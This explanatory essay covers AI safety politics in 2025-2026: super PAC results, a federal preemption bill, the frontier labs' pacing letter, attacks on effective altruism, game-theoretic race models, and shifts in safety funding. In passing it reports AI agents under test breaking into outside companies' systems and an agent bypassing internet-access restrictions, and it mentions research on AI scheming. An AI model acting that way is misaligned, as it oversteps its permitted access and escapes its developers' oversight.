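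When Leading the Future did take risks, it often lost. Its biggest bet on a competitive race in November was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout won a North Carolina primary in March with $500,000 of the network's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), but she also lost in November.

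These results are weak evidence of how much power AI money has, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. That is also a problem for Public First, because its plan depends on having champions in both parties and its successes were mostly Democrats. Carson had expected to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, but Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress.

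Public opinion, at least, had moved strongly against AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some candidates backed by the industry shifted too. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But people who dislike a data center because it raises their electricity bill may not care about catastrophic risk, and a Congress that listens to them could restrict construction without regulating how models are tested.

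Passing a federal law is still much harder than winning seats. After the results, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A bill would also need the signature of a president who opposes such rules, or enough votes to override his veto. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these points, as they did with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

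### The Great American AI Act

Given the balance of votes in Congress, safety advocates will probably have to trade something for a federal law. They had a chance to discuss a trade in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

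Safety groups attacked the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht criticizes the advertisements for dwelling on preemption, which they linked to murders and school shootings, while leaving out what the draft would have done for safety. Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He is mainly concerned about the effect on the next politician who wants to try a compromise. That politician may share the movement's fears about frontier AI but disagree with its allies about jobs, copyright or privacy, and may decide to avoid the subject after seeing what happened to Trahan.

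He traces the rejection to the groups' earlier decisions to treat time as being on their side and to build a very broad alliance against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Child-safety campaigners, labor unions and right-wing populists all wanted to keep state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Most of these allies have no particular interest in catastrophic risk and would not give up state laws on children or workers in return for stricter testing of frontier models. The alliance that blocked preemption may therefore be unable to accept any deal that includes it.

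The case for waiting is stronger than Leicht's criticism of the advertisements might suggest, and he calls neither choice unreasonable. States were still passing laws, public concern was growing, and each year seemed likely to bring a better offer. If the groups had accepted preemption, they would have given up state legislation, their most productive route, and the allies who had protected it. Anthropic and Public First Action had said they could accept preemption in return for stronger safeguards, so the case for waiting depends largely on whether a more enforceable federal copy of the state laws would meet that condition.

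In an example with invented numbers, the state laws are worth 3 points for safety, the draft 5, and a better federal law later 9. If waiting either brings the better law or leaves the state laws in place, it is the right choice when the better law has more than a one in three chance. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a later Congress overrides the states and gives nothing in return, the better law needs a chance above 43 percent. The November elections make the better law more likely and the bad outcome less likely, which favors the groups' decision to wait, although the president's veto works against them.

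The calculation leaves out the harm of delay, which should trouble this movement more than most because many of its members believe that AI could become catastrophically dangerous within a few years. For them, a somewhat weaker law in 2026 might be worth more than an excellent one in 2029. The groups could answer that they would lose little by holding out, since the draft's testing rules would not have prevented a catastrophe, but then they would need to explain why similar state laws were worth defending.

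### A small field

Leicht thinks the trouble is that Washington has only a few well-connected safety groups, all following much the same tactics, so donors who disagree with those tactics have almost nobody else to fund. He does not blame any single organization for committing to one strategy. He proposes more groups with different political allies. These would give politicians more than one version of AI safety to support, but they would also make it easier for an opponent to find a group willing to accept a weak deal.

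Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint about safety research. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few places, share friends and partners, and publish on forums that most academics do not read. METR, which helped invent responsible scaling policies, has hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organization, became head of safety at the federal testing center and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith, but the appearance of a conflict remains.

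The closeness can also distort the research. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare work on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with experiments fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. They argue that in both cases a close-knit group that hoped or feared it would find something was liable to read too much into ambiguous behavior. They take the danger seriously and want stricter methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers.

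AI safety researchers built a community separate from academia because most academics dismissed the subject until recently and universities could not afford the largest models. Even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper, and researchers who expect dramatic change within years are unwilling to wait for journals. Bypassing journals puts them at a disadvantage in politics, however, because lawmakers cannot check the research and have to judge its source. If a think tank, a model evaluator and a congressional fellow all depend on the same funder, lawmakers may treat their advice as coming from a single source. Newsom relied on a panel led by well-known academics, including an opponent of SB 1047. Their support for disclosure was useful to Wiener because nobody could mistake them for his allies.

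## 2025 and 2026: calls to pace AI and the attack on effective altruism

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written in an essay that AI was more like something grown than something made, and that its builders did not fully understand it. Within a year, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower progress, and the administration was attacking effective altruism by name.

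### Sacks and regulatory capture

Sacks claimed that Anthropic's fear was a commercial tactic and that the rules it wanted would hurt its competitors. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) rejects the first claim, judging that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about what the technology is. The second claim could still be true, because a rule can protect a company even if its leaders sincerely believe in the rule.

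The laws Anthropic supported are better evidence of whether it sought regulatory capture. California's SB 53, which it endorsed in 2025, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Regulatory capture usually works by burdening newcomers, and this law mostly spares them. The charge is stronger against an agreement to slow down, which could keep today's leading companies ahead.

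Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks the company's existence makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. Like Sacks, Shapira accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, but Sacks objects to the company's complaints, whereas Shapira wants it to stop building AI.

### The pacing letter

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models the problem they describe.

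In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had entered outside companies' systems, and other developers later reported similar incidents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden".

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later reached 1,386. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

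The signatories wanted Washington to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and that they went to Washington because no company or country can slow down alone. The 2026 letter's much smaller request won over people who run leading AI companies, none of which had agreed to the immediate six-month halt proposed in the 2023 letter.

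### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the July attack had made pacing agreements between American companies "more viable". The Free Press Journal lists two more departures, both from Google DeepMind. One of them, Josh Engels, moved to METR because he thought current models were not aligned well enough to safely help improve their successors.

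Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists Amodei's three steps as embedded third-party evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company and can see models before the public does. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

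| Proposal | What it asks for | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government support for developing tools to slow AI research, should that become necessary | Washington's to begin; other countries' for an international effort; rivals' and China's if anyone uses the tools |
| Amodei's first step | Outside evaluators inside each company | None for Anthropic's own; rivals' if everyone is to be watched |
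| Amodei's second step | Coordination among companies on speed | Rivals', and probably some protection from antitrust law |
| Amodei's third step | Cooperation among governments | China's above all |

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported independent oversight and a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. His chief scientist, however, had signed the July letter.

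Skeptics of the competitive explanation had long said that companies that felt trapped in a race would lobby for rules that slowed everyone. The statements of 2026 are the best evidence so far that some companies do feel trapped, but that evidence is limited. Altman told Washington he would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, which need not slow anybody. In June Amodei had published an essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised money to support it, but testing is a weaker demand than coordination on speed.

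The essay is also in tension with Anthropic's own policy. Amodei warned that no amount of competitive pressure should justify letting capabilities advance faster than alignment and monitoring. But in the scaling policy it revised in February, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor cannot show that its own model is safe.

### The administration's campaign

Trump rejected the warnings within days. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told a technology conference, and on social media he compared fear of AI to his impeachments. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organizations. Scribner (2026) collects these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's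 new AI bogeyman* and explains that the administration thinks the safety movement's ideas would make America fall behind China.

Forlini reports a second worry, that any slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. She also describes the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, likewise writes that the administration casts effective altruists as the enemy. The memo in which Trump's political adviser named Amodei among the builders of the EA network is part of the same effort.

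Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, wrote the fullest version of the case in The Free Press. He argued that effective altruism is the ideological force behind AI safety, and that its followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He used Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he would give his fortune away to protect humanity but stole billions from customers, as a warning that such language can hide self-interest. Bankman-Fried's case shows that a person can use EA ideas dishonestly, but it is little evidence of whether Coxon or Amodei has done so. Judging arguments by their authors' interests would also mean discounting Sankar's, since Palantir sells AI software to the military.

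The movement also had critics on the left. The New Republic called effective altruism a moral permission structure for the very rich, and accused its adherents of deferring to a chosen elite and excusing concentrated power. Sankar's complaint about control is similar, but the magazine regards the Trump administration as part of the same problem.

### What the funding ties prove

The Stanford Review went further and claimed that the whole sequence, from the July letter to Amodei's essay, was a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. Its article is useful because it lists many connections.

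Several of these connections are solid. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support, as its organizers openly said. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both tied to Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving is among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which investigated the July incident with METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had worked at Coefficient Giving. Anyone assessing the investigation's independence has good reason to ask about these connections.

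Other connections are weak, such as an old EA Forum account, a former relationship with someone from FTX, or a job at an institute whose founder the newspaper calls an effective altruist. Campaign money is also a poor guide to what people want. The Review notes that Anthropic is the top contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte, but Obernolte co-wrote the Great American AI Act, which safety groups with EA connections fought.

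The claim about Coxon rests mostly on timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which came from an account less than a week old. Within 15 minutes, Encode's general counsel, Daniel Kokotajlo and others had shared it. This makes it very likely that Coxon arranged his publicity in advance and that some people knew. Most people who resign in protest and want attention do the same. The timing doesn't show that anyone directed him, and nobody in the network could have planned the security failure that OpenAI itself disclosed.

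The Review also describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked for the means to do so later. It ends by asking whether safety is a cover for "ultimate motives" that it never names. People who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also fund research, organize letters and seize on an alarming incident, so evidence of organization doesn't show whether the concern for safety is sincere or a cover.

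The main reply from an EA organization came from Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who told AFP that the movement is much more than AI safety. He is right, but this doesn't answer Sacks's complaint, since EA money does pay for a good deal of the work Sacks objects to. Scott Alexander's reply addresses the complaint more directly. Most of the AI researchers in the survey he cited were academics, so worry about extinction extends well beyond the organizations Sacks attacks.

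The campaign did not obviously work. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She also says that hostility to AI seemed to have grown. The incidents and resignations may explain that growth better than the insults do. Some people she describes worry that making effective altruism a partisan enemy could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

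### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

The insults accompany a serious objection. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful AI will come from China, and the world may be no safer. The administration also claims that the danger is a hoax. If that were true, there would be nothing to gain by slowing down, even if China agreed to do the same.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in The Free Press that slowing AI development would not necessarily make it safer. Fudenberg and Koh cite him among those who argue that rivals press ahead when one developer holds back. This argument does not depend on the claim that the danger is a hoax, so a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose a slowdown.

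*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, answers that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. They doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, and they argue that a race makes nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less likely to succeed. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much less risk. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

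The two sides differ most over how much the winner gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this as the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how quickly the winner could turn AI into military power. A country in the model either pauses completely or races and accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If two countries each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 28 percent, compared with 15 percent if only one raced. So stopping alone could make the world safer and still be a terrible decision for the country that stopped, if defeat was as bad as Sacks thinks.

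*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If governments behave at all like that, a policy of keeping China far behind would make its developers take more risks. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, so the result justifies further study but doesn't settle the question.

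The objection is much stronger against coordination on speed among American companies than against some of the other proposals. Tools for a future slowdown do not delay American AI development, and an evaluator inside Anthropic delays it only slightly. Even if the companies coordinate, a country with a lead can use part of it for safety work without losing it, and the chip controls that many safety groups support are meant to lengthen that lead. A slowdown that lasts longer than the lead needs either China's agreement or a judgment that slowing down is worth losing the lead.

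### When two companies keep racing

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published two models in 2026 of when selfish companies would hold back without government intervention. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on whichever company's technology is more advanced, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Each company therefore weighs the growth in its profits against the chance of disaster. It continues if, for example, another month of progress would raise its profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival also stops.

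If each company sees at once that the other has stopped, they never go past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly enough, it is possible that neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. When a company thinks its rival may be the sort that never stops, low trust makes disaster certain, while under moderate trust disaster may or may not follow. At moderate trust, faster detection can do harm for a while, because a company then loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first.

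In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than capability can. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. "Pacing" means that both companies' capabilities advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge. If one company has fallen behind, it hurries to catch up while the leader waits. Pacing in this model therefore reduces the leader's advantage, which is some reassurance to people who fear that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead.

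They find that companies always race when the risk is low and always pace when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. To illustrate with invented numbers in the paper's formulas, suppose that at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as capability can.

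The two companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both pace. Pacing is then better for both if racing carries a more than 10 percent risk of disaster each year. But a company that took its rival's behavior as given would keep racing until the risk reached 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, pacing lasts only if each company can see the other speed up and would race in response.

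Hidden progress therefore does a lot of damage. The public sees the models a company releases, but the company may have stronger ones inside. If it can race unseen for a time L, it gains a lead of L(1 − g). With a delay of six months and g at one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work, and the rival responds too late to erase it. Besides checking whether a model is safe, the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step would shorten this delay, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators see.

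The 2013 model seemed to show the opposite, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In that model each team chooses only once, so it can use information only to judge how hard it must compete. In the 2026 models companies choose repeatedly, so they can also use information to make their restraint depend on what their competitors do. Real companies use information in both ways, which is a reason to share progress through a trusted evaluator instead of announcing every gain to competitors.

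Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about profits. If companies also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier. Their model includes only two companies, which probably makes agreement look simpler than it is.

### More companies and a common speed limit

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens as more companies compete to build AGI. Each company divides scarce resources, such as computing power and researchers, between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because if one stayed out, another would get there instead.

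This supports the criticism that founding another careful company makes things worse, unless its care changes how the others behave. It also supports remedies that a critic of regulatory capture would oppose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments, or a cautious public developer joining the race can improve matters in some circumstances.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem. It considers a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and a disaster at any of them ruins all three.

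Gan gives a formula for how much safety a company must gain before it accepts one more month of delay: Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the result is about 8.3 percent, meaning that a month's delay has to lower the total hazard by 0.083. Under a rule that bound all three companies equally, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent.

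Competition for the lead raises the figure by 7.5 percentage points. The other 0.5 points of the difference arise because a company takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
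| No contest for the lead, each company chooses alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's model starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which a full common rule would lower by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the improvement. If companies first have to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 percent, but the average falls to 44 percent when Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Competition for the lead therefore explains much of the danger in his model, but the claim that it explains nearly all of it depends on removing the contest first and on a very pessimistic starting point.

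He also tests what happens if only one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 percent share. The other two slow down only from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. It is smaller than supporters of unilateral promises hoped, but larger than implied by the usual warning that rivals would simply take over.

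Gan calculated these results for a scenario, taking the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose the 50 percent he assumed. The fullest common rule is close to a halt, and nobody in the industry has proposed anything like it. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of the race, so his results cannot be used to answer Sacks or Cowen.

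### The training pauses

The summer's pauses offer some evidence of what companies lose by stopping. After the July incident, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it used to prepare its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

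OpenAI's competitors carried on. Press reports from August mention a new open-weight model from Meta, Grok 4.6 from Musk's company and an experimental model from DeepSeek in China. Yet OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the big run. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position by pausing for a few weeks.

The second pause was broader. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Mowshowitz noted on 26 November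 that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The pause must therefore have at least partly ended within about two months. Google had meanwhile released another model, Gemini Neon, to very good early reviews.

Companies can evidently stop for weeks without waiting for their rivals, which counts against the strongest form of the objection about losing the lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to repair failures in their own security, not to give safety research years to catch up, and a company that cannot contain its agents has selfish reasons to stop. No other company joined them, and nobody has tried a pause long enough for a competitor to build a model it would not otherwise have had.

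### The accord, China and the search for a measure

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor what its models can do, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it states that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

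Trump thus endorsed audits for the danger two weeks after calling it a hoax. The accord includes part of Amodei's first step but none of the second, because it does not mention how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that in his model the accord would not slow the race. By his estimates, if every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, each would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

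The outside auditors could still help in a way Gan does not model. If they tracked unreleased models and told the other signatories when one was racing ahead, they would shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's account. But the accord does not require anyone to publish audit results, and regular meetings among competitors may raise antitrust questions.

After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits the pace of AI development. On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that superintelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation"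 and would not allow it. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) links his opposition to a fear of being held back in the race with China. His position is compatible with an incident channel but not with the global cooperation in Amodei's third step, unless he would treat a direct deal with Xi differently.

Anyone who wants a common pace also has to decide what to measure. Gan's rule would limit the share of computing power that goes into capability research, which requires inspecting how each company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and that the government cap it. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using these figures to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so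 a lower figure means a better model.

OpenAI's measure is the easiest to compute, and publishing it would give rivals some of the information needed for pacing. But it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Much recent progress came from the reinforcement learning that follows, which is the training OpenAI paused in August. A company could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much more capable. Outsiders also could not be sure that the published figure described the company's best model unless someone inside checked.

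## How the disputes changed what was funded

A small number of donors close to effective altruism have paid for much of the work of outside checks on AI companies. For years critics told these donors that they underrated competition, avoided politics and trusted the companies too much. The donors' spending has since changed a great deal, but much of the change has explanations other than this criticism.

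### What the figures show

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026, posted as lukeprog) that Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of other donors it advises. The Good Ventures amount is well above the roughly $600 million that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to all causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

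The best figures for funding of a single purpose come from a late-2025 event page advertising a talk. Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* says that Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants were $40 million in 2024 and were projected to reach $130 million or more in 2025. A dash in the table means there is no reliable figure.

| Year | Technical research | Policy research, advocacy and building the field | All AI safety | Donor |
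|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | — | — | About $9 million | All donors |
| 2024 | $40 million | — | — | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | Over $130 million (projected) | About $270 million, by subtraction | Over $400 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | — | — | About $1 billion (planned) | Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving |

The 2017 total must have left out the OpenAI grant, which was worth $10 million in its first year alone. Even with that added, Coefficient's 2025 grants were about 20 times what all donors gave in 2017. The 2025 total is also less reliable than it looks, because Coefficient shared it privately with a former employee who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

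If both 2025 figures are right, technical research received about a third of Coefficient's AI money. The rest went to work ranging from think-tank papers to campaigns against bills, which the available totals do not separate. Some grants would be hard to classify anyway. For example, 80,000 Hours describes how Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, encouraged the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to start a fellowship in practical policy skills. That grant supported a policy research group, but its purpose was to build the field.

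Even Coefficient's total for all causes is uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts it at over $6 billion by mid-2026, while *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story on WFTV, puts it at more than $8 billion by November. Part of the gap may come from counting promised grants, since Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

### The quarrel over advocacy

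The missing split between research and advocacy matters because one of the sharpest funding disputes was about that split. The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington group that asked Congress for binding rules on catastrophic risk. In April 2024 it published a draft law under which a new federal agency would license the most dangerous AI systems. It lost its funding in 2025, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, criticized the funders in a series of seven posts on the EA Forum.

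Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that it should have three advocates for every researcher. A policy idea has no effect until someone turns it into legislative text and persuades legislators to vote for it. By his account, the field already had about a dozen good ideas that nobody was promoting, so donors gained little by paying for more.

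He blamed the makeup of the grantmaking teams, which he said had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. Academic-style thinkers may feel more comfortable with research, find it easier to judge, and know many of the researchers personally. To test this, he checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI staff at five large funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. A similar search found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

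The four-to-one ratio depends on how Green-Lowe sorted people's careers, and he had just lost his own funding. The ratio is also close to the one he found in the whole field, so the teams may reflect the people available to hire. But 80,000 Hours, which is much friendlier to the funders, supports his description of how they decide. It says AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

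Green-Lowe wanted AI funders to use written scoring, though he would let them overrule a score if they explained why. He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where everyone could see the scores. A program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He asked what Open Philanthropy thought his group should have achieved for $2 million, in bills edited, meetings held or press coverage, and said nobody had ever told him.

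The comparison only partly works. A housing program exists to provide apartments, but meetings with congressional aides are only a means to an end, and scoring a group on them would encourage it to hold more. Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance offers almost no feedback, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't and nobody will know which grant made the difference. A score is therefore a poor forecast of success, but that doesn't weaken his more modest demand that funders write down what they are looking for so that others can argue with it.

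He sent his last post to the five funders before publishing it. Several corrected details, but in his view none answered the main point. Muehlhauser gave some general answers in 2026, after Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a group Coefficient likes may still be short of money because it is looking for other donors, has found new uses for money since its last grant, is waiting for someone to review it, or wants to do extra work that falls below Coefficient's threshold for value. The last reason could cover almost any refusal, and an applicant who hears it cannot tell whether the funder has a low opinion of the group or of advocacy in general.

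Funders also had ordinary reasons for caution about advocacy. American tax law penalizes private foundations for grants earmarked for lobbying, so lobbying needs other sources of funding. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted past grants for advocacy that had provoked a political backlash. A group asking Congress to create a licensing agency was likely to raise the same worry.

The same donors did pay for other campaigns, so the claim that EA donors would not fund advocacy is too strong. 80,000 Hours lists the 2025 campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws among the work that depended on philanthropy, and Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna try to influence AI companies through policy advocacy and lobbying. They seem to have preferred a broad alliance defending existing state laws to a small group with a very ambitious federal bill. That preference may have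 been wise, but without written criteria outsiders can only infer it from who received the money.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including research on whether AI systems could be conscious, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was among the groups that lost access to Good Ventures' money. 80,000 Hours cites the episode as a warning to future grantmakers that a donor can overrule even long-standing advisers.

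Moskovitz explained in comments on the EA Forum that he had limited attention and energy for defending grants, and that each additional area gave opponents something else to attack. This is the clearest case of a donor in this field changing course partly because of criticism. But the criticism was that some of the causes were strange, and it had little to do with competition between AI companies. A donor who responds to ridicule may become more careful about appearances without getting better at judging that competition.

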